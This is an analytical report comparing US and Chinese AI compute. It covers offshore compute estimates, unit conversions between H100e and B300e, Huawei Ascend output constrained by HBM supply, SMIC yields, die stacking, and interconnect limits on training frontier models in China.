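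The policy views of the people making the estimates also matter most for the offshore figure. Zakaria wants the government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, and King's series explores similar rules. A large and very uncertain number is a good argument for such rules. Khan supports tight controls on chip sales. With Georgia Adamson and others, he wrote *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which warned against exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to Chinese customers. A big American lead when compute is counted by location supports the view that limits on chip sales work, and a big offshore total supports closing the gap that lets Chinese developers rent chips abroad. These views don't make the estimates wrong. ChinaTalk publishes its simulation code, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun it with different assumptions.

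### The installed total or one year's additions

Some of the largest published ratios compare the new chips each country gains in a single year. The Institute for Progress calculated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, cites the institute's estimates that 2026 production will be 6.89 million B300e for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large.

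The installed totals are much closer, because China's total includes the Nvidia chips it bought legally over several years, smuggled chips, and the output of Huawei's domestic competitors. The yearly ratios better indicate where the totals would go if China had to rely on its own production. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity, by which he probably means installed compute.

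| Estimate | What it compares | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tao, from Epoch AI's 2025 shares | Compute by country, 70% against 15% | about 5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute by country since 2022, 72% against 10% | about 7 |
| Pilz and Khan | Compute by user | 8.1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Compute by location | 11 |
| King | Compute owned, 2026 projection | over 20 |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31 |
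| Feith | US production in 2026 against Huawei's | 43–111 |

### Arithmetic or memory

ChinaTalk's count includes about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company designed to comply with the American rules of October 2023. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, so these chips add only 224,000 H100e to the count. But its memory is faster, moving 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35 for the H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, as much as ChinaTalk's arithmetic-based total for all the chips in China.

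The right figure depends on what the chips are used for. Peak operations are a reasonable first guide for training, but bandwidth often matters more for inference. Zakaria himself says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference.

Chips like the H20 probably explain much of the drop in Pilz and Khan's developer ratio from 10 to 6.2. For most of the period since 2022, American rules limited arithmetic speed more tightly than memory, so the chips that reached China legally had high memory bandwidth relative to their speed. Based on hardware specifications alone, Chinese developers are therefore at a smaller disadvantage when serving customers than when training new models.

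Those specifications probably overstate the performance of domestic chips, which make up a growing share of the total. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, measured by rated speed.

### Converting B300e into H100e

Pilz and Khan use the B300e, while ChinaTalk and Epoch use the H100e. There are several defensible exchange rates between them.

A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. TPP, the measure in the American export rules, multiplies trillions of operations a second by their bit length. The B300 can perform around 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's 15,832. Comparing operations a second at each chip's fastest gives a ratio of 7.6, because the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

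| Basis of comparison | H100e per B300e | 670,000 B300e in H100e | 1 million H100e in B300e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 1.6 million | 420,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations | 2.5 | 1.7 million | 400,000 |
| TPP | 3.8 | 2.5 million | 260,000 |
| Each chip's fastest format | 7.6 | 5.1 million | 130,000 |

The last row is the least useful for training, because developers can't train a model entirely in 4-bit numbers. Results on real workloads vary about as widely as the specifications. The Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell's performance ranges from near parity with the H200 to about five times the H200's, depending on the task.

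These rates are needed to compare two estimates of offshore compute. Kok and colleagues report that, before the November restrictions, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms would be able to use about one million H100e in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. Pilz and Khan's newer estimate for the same date is 670,000 B300e, which is 1.7 times as much compute by 8-bit operations and 2.5 times as much by TPP, although the number of units is a third lower.

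Converting the units doesn't make the two figures agree. They would match only if a B300 were worth 1.5 H100s, less than any rate in the table. The estimates must count different numbers of chips, either because Chinese firms rented faster than the institute expected or because Pilz and Khan found or assumed more clusters. The higher estimate seems more likely. ChinaTalk had already counted just over a million H100e offshore in early 2026, so the institute's projection would be right only if that total barely grew for the rest of the year, when Chinese companies were by all accounts rushing to secure overseas capacity. Growth from ChinaTalk's figure to 1.7 million would still be much slower than the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year.

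The choice of unit may also help explain why Pilz and Khan find an American lead of 11 times by location, while Epoch's customs data give about 7. A Blackwell chip is worth 2.5 H100s by 8-bit operations and 3.8 by TPP. Switching from 8-bit operations to TPP therefore raises the American total relative to China's, because American data centres have far more Blackwells. The switch could multiply the ratio by at most 1.5, from 7 to just under 11, and only if every American chip were a Blackwell and no chip in China were. The true effect must be smaller, and rapid American construction during 2026 probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

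### The share one developer can use

National totals include chips that run recommendation feeds or bank chatbots, or sit in half-empty local data centres. For frontier models, the compute that individual developers control is a better measure.

Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300e each, and the top five Chinese developers 130,000. Their central estimate is that the American average is 10 times the Chinese one, with an 80% chance that the ratio is between 6 and 18. Even a ratio of 6 would put the Chinese developers at a big disadvantage.

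Compute is unevenly distributed among the five Chinese developers. They average 130,000 each, or 650,000 in total, but Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its AI models, has about 350,000 of that, or 54%. The other four share 300,000, an average of 75,000 each. An average American leader has about 4 times as much compute as Seed, 18 times as much as the average of the other four, and 39 times as much as DeepSeek, which has about 35,000.

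ByteDance's extra compute has not made it the obvious leader in China. Much smaller companies made the two Chinese models that came closest to the American frontier in the summer's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although government evaluators have concentrated on models that anyone can download. But its compute does make ByteDance the only Chinese developer with a real prospect of matching the scale of American projects. A new limit on ByteDance's offshore clusters would reduce China's total compute more than the same limit on any other Chinese developer.

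To estimate roughly how long a training run would take with these amounts, suppose a developer gets 30% of its chips' peak 8-bit speed, which is fairly typical, and that a B300e is worth 2.5 H100e. DeepSeek's 35,000 B300e would then perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so DeepSeek could repeat that run in a little over two days with all its chips, or in about three weeks with a tenth of them. Using all their chips, DeepSeek would need about five months for a run ten times the size of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, Seed would need two weeks, and the average American leader would need four days.

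No developer can use all its chips this way, because most of them are serving customers or running experiments, and a large run works best on chips in one place. Training needs fast links between the chips, but engineers in Beijing need only an ordinary connection to start a run and watch its progress. ChinaTalk therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that communication delays probably prevent Chinese developers from using offshore compute for large training runs. A ChinaTalk reader made a similar objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Distance does become a problem when a developer has to split one run between Johor and Inner Mongolia, so 100,000 chips at one site are considerably more useful for training than the same number spread over ten.

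## How many AI chips China can make

The computing power China can produce in a year is the number of AI chips its factories finish multiplied by the performance of each chip. Huawei supplies most of it, so most estimates start with Huawei. In 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips the company can finish. By 2028 memory should be less scarce, and the modest performance of each chip will limit Huawei's output of computing power about as much.

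### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI modelled Huawei's production for 2026 by working out where the company could get memory and how many chips each supply would equip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
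| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

The two 950 models use the same logic dies but different memory. A 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as roughly 0.5 H100e. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit number format used for these figures. Epoch therefore compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which gives about 0.8 H100e.

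Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, each with 6.6 times the computing power on average, so its total would be 26 times as large. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch's uncertainty range. The estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is probably about right, because The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship that many. The mix of models is less certain.

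Real performance is likely to be lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Counting each 910C as 0.6 of an H100 would lower Huawei's total to about 790,000 H100e.

Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) call the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. That is fair for memory, since the larger version of the 950DT has 144 gigabytes, slightly more than the H200, and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, about a sixth slower. But it does arithmetic only half as fast.

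### The memory shortage

Much of Huawei's recent output depended on memory it can no longer legally buy. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US export controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.

The older Ascend 910B takes four of these stacks and the 910C takes eight. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which together contain 6.1 million stacks. Epoch assumes one chip in five fails during packaging, so Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

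The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch looked at two distributors of Samsung memory whose monthly revenue had jumped, treated everything above their normal revenue as smuggling, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It calls the result highly speculative. The estimate may also be too high, because HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), and at a higher price the same revenue would mean less memory.

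When the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT, with some help from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many dies.) Epoch treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Much of the growth in wafer starts in 2026 will therefore increase chip output only in 2027.

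A rough calculation suggests that Huawei's output would stay roughly flat for a year after the stockpile runs out, as long as CXMT keeps to this schedule and Huawei goes on making the 950PR. If CXMT grows steadily between year-ends, the wafers for 2027's chips will average about 32,000 a month, about four times the average for 2026's chips. Even if Huawei gets a slightly smaller share, that would be enough for nearly a million 950DTs of the smaller, 96-gigabyte version, up from 240,000. The increase would add about 360,000 H100e, roughly replacing the 344,000 H100e of 910Cs that Huawei will no longer be able to make.

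CXMT may well miss it. In October 2026, two people familiar with the company told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's H200, met specifications. The yield at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader, is around 70%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory. One of the sources also said CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in testing.

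Output could rise quickly, since a yield of 70% would nearly triple it from the same number of wafers. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yields. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes even small quantities as a milestone that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4, in July 2026.

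Price increases also suggest a shortage. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive. Bloomberg put the increase for the 950DT at 60% in a report published by The Straits Times as *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The report also says that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which equals half of the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026.

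### Why the 950PR uses slower memory

Huawei has partly worked around the shortage through design. A language model answers a question in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole question at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. During decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters again for every piece, so slow memory hurts decode much more than prefill.

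Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second, half as fast as the 910C. It can read its whole memory about 12 times a second, compared with 34 for an H200. Huawei has published little about this memory, but Epoch infers that it resembles LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large volumes. Epoch bases this on a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

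Forecasts of Huawei's output based on Chinese-made HBM exclude the 950PR. Epoch projects that with only this HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 2026 figure is 0.5%, or 120,000 H100e compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Including the 950PR raises Huawei's 2026 output to 495,000 H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's. This is a better estimate of what Huawei could make this year without foreign memory, although the additional chips are poorly suited to much of the work. Huawei's roadmap includes no further chips of this kind before 2030, but Epoch says a severe enough shortage could change the plan.

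### SMIC, yields and lithography

SMIC's supply of logic dies does not limit Huawei's output in Epoch's model, partly because Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei ordered them through an intermediary, and TSMC says it complied with all regulations.

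A 910C contains two such dies and a 910B contains one. Making all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch counts from late 2024 to the end of 2026 would take about 2.4 million dies, or 3 million allowing for packaging failures. If all of those dies came from TSMC, Huawei will run out of its Taiwanese dies at about the same time as it runs out of foreign memory. SMIC will then have to supply nearly all of Huawei's dies.

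SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, fits 224 million. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and can print much finer patterns in a single exposure. DUV machines can make denser chips than N+3 does, but each further increase in density needs more exposures, which slows production and adds errors.

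A larger share of SMIC's chips are also defective. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield at 7 nm below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is e^(−DA). In Epoch's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects.

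The formula also explains why Huawei's 950 does almost 40% less arithmetic than the 910C that came before it. McGuire reads the drop as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips. Epoch attributes it to Huawei choosing smaller dies to improve yield. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect density, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Performance per square millimetre is about the same in both, so a wafer of 950 dies would give roughly twice as much usable computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. The two explanations are compatible, since shrinking the die is a sensible response to a poor process.

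At that yield, a standard wafer would supply about 50 good dies, and the 950s in Epoch's estimate would take about 4,000 wafers a month. That is far fewer than the 30,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use for HBM, but SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips and serve other customers.

Epoch expects China's efforts to build its own advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to make chips no denser than a 5 nm equivalent. Huawei and SMIC have more ambitious joint plans, including 3 nm chips, according to Blablová and Rahman. Even an early breakthrough in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would matter mainly in the 2030s, because a laboratory prototype has to be developed into a machine that runs reliably all day, and SMIC would then need to develop a manufacturing process for it.

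### From scarce memory to weak chips

Huawei's output also equals the gigabytes of usable HBM it gets multiplied by the computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. Epoch uses this formula to separate the two causes of Nvidia's lead. The comparison below covers only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, so it excludes the 950PR and all chips with foreign memory.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
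|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT and XMC start more wafers and get better yields, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, eight times as much as in 2026, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million.

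The figure for Nvidia depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, its main chip for that year. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes because memory is now so scarce that even Nvidia is cutting back. With 1 terabyte in each chip, the same supply of HBM would equip only a quarter as many chips, and the total lead would fall from about 100 times to about 25. Epoch's uncertainty range allows for a similar drop and keeps the lead above 20 times.

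Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC for the same amount of memory, and might run short of those instead.

Huawei does better on bandwidth, with 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. It should therefore be easier for Chinese factories to supply chips for serving models than for training them, as long as customers accept the price. Epoch assumed prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the two chips would offer equal bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT's price rose by 60%, it would offer less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

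### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei has published its chip plans for the rest of the decade and recently moved up the Ascend 960, which was due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Rotating chairman David Wang now says the first version, the 960DT, will launch in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

| Chip | Planned release | H100e per chip | Manufacturing |
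|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.5 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2 | Probably SMIC N+4, about 20% denser |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 4, if the doubling continues | Not known |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Not published | First Ascend with stacked logic |

The earlier launch of the 960 seems unlikely to free China from the limits that American controls impose on its AI development, although *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) suggests it could. The 960 uses the same process as the 950, so most of its extra speed has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. A chip with twice the silicon does twice the work but uses twice as much of each wafer. Launching the 960 earlier would therefore give developers stronger individual chips, which are useful for training, without adding much to the total computing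 power that SMIC and CXMT can support.

A single failure during packaging ruins all the dies and memory stacks in the package, so each failure wastes more components when the package is larger.

Even if Huawei releases every chip on schedule, the performance gap between its chips and Nvidia's will widen at first. Nvidia's B300 performs about seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970 will be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 came out.

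### The most optimistic case for 2030

Epoch also made a deliberately generous forecast for 2030. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million wafers a month for all kinds of working memory, well above some estimates of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100e that year. With 1.4 million wafers a month, the same method gives 8 to 13 million.

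An output of 12 million H100e in 2030 would be more than four times all the computing power that ChinaTalk counted for Chinese users in early 2026, but only about 12% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

The forecast is based only on memory supply. If each wafer of logic dies gave just 20% more computing power than in 2026, SMIC would have to supply 19 to 28 times as many wafers for Ascend chips, or around 75,000 to 110,000 a month. Better yields could perhaps halve that number. Epoch warns that its forecasts up to 2028 would become upper limits if logic dies or packaging ran short, and the same must hold for 2030.

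### Stacking logic dies

Huawei works around the limits of DUV lithography by stacking dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit across two dies, place one on top of the other and join them with very dense copper connections. Each layer still has 5–7 nm transistors, but twice as many fit on the same area. Some signals also travel a shorter distance, because they can go straight up instead of across the die.

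Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded one, from 2026, packs 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. It aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. A folded chip works only if both its dies work. With a yield of 70% per die, about half of two-die phone chips would work, before counting bonding failures. With the same density of defects, only 1% to 2% of chips made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Heat is also a problem because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds. Huawei plans to gain experience with phone chips for several years before it folds its first Ascend AI chip, the 990, in 2030.

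China is in a better position in chip packaging than in lithography. It has a large industry, and American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond chips together. Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though Besi does not say how many of the machines are for logic chips. The controls do cover some of the equipment for making vertical connections through silicon. Huawei would need these connections to stack three or more layers of chips.

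Nvidia plans to stack logic two years earlier, using 1.6 nm dies in its 2028 Feynman generation. LogicFolding may keep Huawei from falling much further behind in the 2030s, but it won't increase the supply of AI chips before then.

### Cambricon, T-Head and the other makers

An estimate for Huawei alone leaves out a growing part of the industry. Cambricon is the best-known independent designer of Chinese AI chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that its revenue had risen 4,300%. Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head, the search company Baidu has its own line, and Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are smaller rivals. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese chips, led by those two companies, are taking market share from Nvidia in the country's AI servers.

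There are two ways to estimate how much these companies add. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would make the national total 1.1 million H100e in 2026. According to ABC News, the brokerage Bernstein expects Huawei to take about 50% of the Chinese AI chip market this year and Nvidia about 8%, leaving 42% for everyone else. If the others charged as much as Huawei for the same computing power, they would add about 740,000 H100e and bring the total to 1.6 million. This total is probably too high, because the 42% also includes foreign makers such as AMD.

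Chinese makers together would therefore produce 5% to 7% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Their output would add 40% to 60% to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted, while the world's total probably more than triples that year.

The smaller chipmakers cannot easily expand the total either, because they need the same scarce memory as Huawei. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as rivals demand more. If the other makers used their share as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese HBM would support about 1.5 million H100e in 2028, including Huawei's 1 million. The shortage has already affected Cambricon, whose latest quarterly sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

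### Outselling Nvidia in China

Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. This is easy to believe, because Bernstein's figures give each company about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia once had about 95%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei still cannot meet demand for Ascend chips and plans to export very few of them.

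But a large share of the Chinese market doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of computing power. The US and Chinese governments have kept out most of Nvidia's chips, so Huawei could lead the market with almost any level of production. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects domestic companies to meet 86% of Chinese demand by 2030, in a market it values at $67 billion. That forecast also doesn't show whether Chinese developers will have as many chips as they want.

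### Have forecasters underestimated China?

Chinese makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars grew much faster than most foreign analysts expected, and chipmakers might do the same. Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. McGuire had used 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, as a deliberately high assumption to show that Huawei would remain far behind even then.

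SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's production because it expected a shortage of HBM to limit output. Huawei got around the shortage with foreign memory stockpiled before the export controls, smuggled memory and Taiwanese dies. The extra chips show that Huawei is very good at stockpiling and evading export controls, but they are much weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make, and those factories will have to provide most of the growth from 2027.

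For 2026, McGuire assumed 1 million chips in his central case and 2 million in his aggressive one, and Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between them. The Institute for Progress's range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300e is lower than Epoch's estimate of 880,000 H100e, which converts to about 230,000 B300e by total processing performance. Yet the conclusions hardly differ. McGuire puts Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in the central case and about 4% in the aggressive one, and he calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

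Predictions of rapid Chinese progress have also failed. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a year, against 13% elsewhere, and thought Chinese chips could catch up as early as the next generation. Huawei's 950DT, which came out later, has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and less than a fifth of that of Nvidia's Rubin.

Most of these forecasters have an interest in the answer. McGuire wants the export controls to remain, and a weak Huawei supports that case. Huang was lobbying for permission to sell in China when he said in 2025 that "China is right behind us". Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that the effective gap is narrowing, but he bases this more on packaging, networking and software than on the chips themselves.

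The comparison with solar panels and batteries is weakest on equipment. Makers of those products could buy the best foreign machines and then compete on scale and price, but SMIC and CXMT have to expand without some of the most important machines in their industry. A surprise seems most likely in memory, because CXMT already has the wafers and could increase its output a great deal through better yields alone. If CXMT doubled its HBM output in 2028, Huawei's production using Chinese HBM would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's production to about 2%.

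## Whether Chinese chips can train frontier models

Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips, and several say they did so in 2026. But the Chinese models closest to the American frontier still seem to depend on Nvidia chips for most of their training. The shortage of domestic chips explains only part of this. A large training run also needs fast links between chips, hardware that keeps working for weeks, and software that makes good use of both. A chip that falls short on any of these can still do well at inference.

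### Why inference is easier to move

The chips in a training run work in step, so one slow chip or link delays the others. The separate groups of chips that serve a finished model do not have to wait for each other.

Training also takes far more memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the finished model takes up 1.6 terabytes, which just fits in the memory of 13 Huawei 910C chips. During training, the chips usually also hold a more precise copy of each parameter, its latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 26 terabytes, enough to fill 200 of the chips before they store any intermediate results.

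Larger groups of chips also fail more often. Suppose that each chip breaks down once every five years on average. A group of 13 would run for more than four months between failures, but a cluster of 8,192 would have one about every five hours, and a cluster of 100,000 every 26 minutes. After each failure, the training run has to go back to its last saved state unless the software can work around the fault. Weak chips make this worse. Five of Huawei's Ascend 950s match the 8-bit speed of one Nvidia B300, so a cluster of 950s with the same computing power has five times as many chips that can fail.

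Chinese commentary makes the same distinction between inference and training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) says that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes one analyst who says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" and cites the cost of large training clusters. Tao's article appeared in the state newspaper Global Times, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

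### Joining weak chips into one system

Huawei and Nvidia both sell groups of chips that share one very fast network, and Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by putting many more in each group. Nvidia's standard group, the NVL72, is a single rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks, and a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD will fill 160 cabinets. The chip counts, link speeds and dates below come from Epoch AI.

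| System | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | Link speed per chip | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 | 1.0 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 15,500 | 1.1 TB/s | Late 2027 |

An Atlas 950 has as much theoretical computing power as 23 of Nvidia's racks. How much of that power a single training run can use depends on the network.

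Inside an NVL72, any chip can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, even when all 72 are sending at once. Between racks, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. The chips in a CloudMatrix 384 can also all send data to one another at full speed, but that speed is less than half the NVL72's.

Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in tiers. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a chip in another pod has to pass through several switches and compete with other traffic. The 1 terabyte a second in Huawei's specification is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can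 cross from one half of the system to the other in a second, which would settle the question.

A tiered network works well if most of the traffic stays local or consists of small messages. Mixture-of-experts models such as V4 Pro can meet that condition. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The chips then exchange many messages, but Huawei says 96% of these are only two bytes long.

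DeepSeek's report contains a formula that helps to show how fast the links must be. Let C be the number of operations a chip performs per second and B the number of bytes it can send per second. In V4 Pro, each byte that goes to or from an expert comes with 6,144 operations of work. The chip can therefore send data while it calculates, without ever waiting, as long as

C / B ≤ 6,144.

An Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so it needs 163 gigabytes of data a second, about a sixth of its rated link speed. A B300 is five times as fast and needs about 800 gigabytes a second, which is nearly all of its link speed inside the rack and eight times its link speed outside. Slower chips are easier to keep supplied with data, so Huawei's approach is more reasonable than a comparison of link speeds suggests.

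But the formula covers only the traffic between experts, and measurements on real hardware suggest that other communication causes bigger delays. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of V4 Pro on CloudMatrix 384 hardware. Before optimisation, communication took up 52% of the processors' working time. Only about a seventh of that communication time was spent on expert traffic. Nearly half was spent combining partial results and sharing parameter updates, and more than a third passing results from one block of layers to the next. The processors' small memory contributed to the communication time because the team had to split individual layers across several processors.

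### CANN and CUDA

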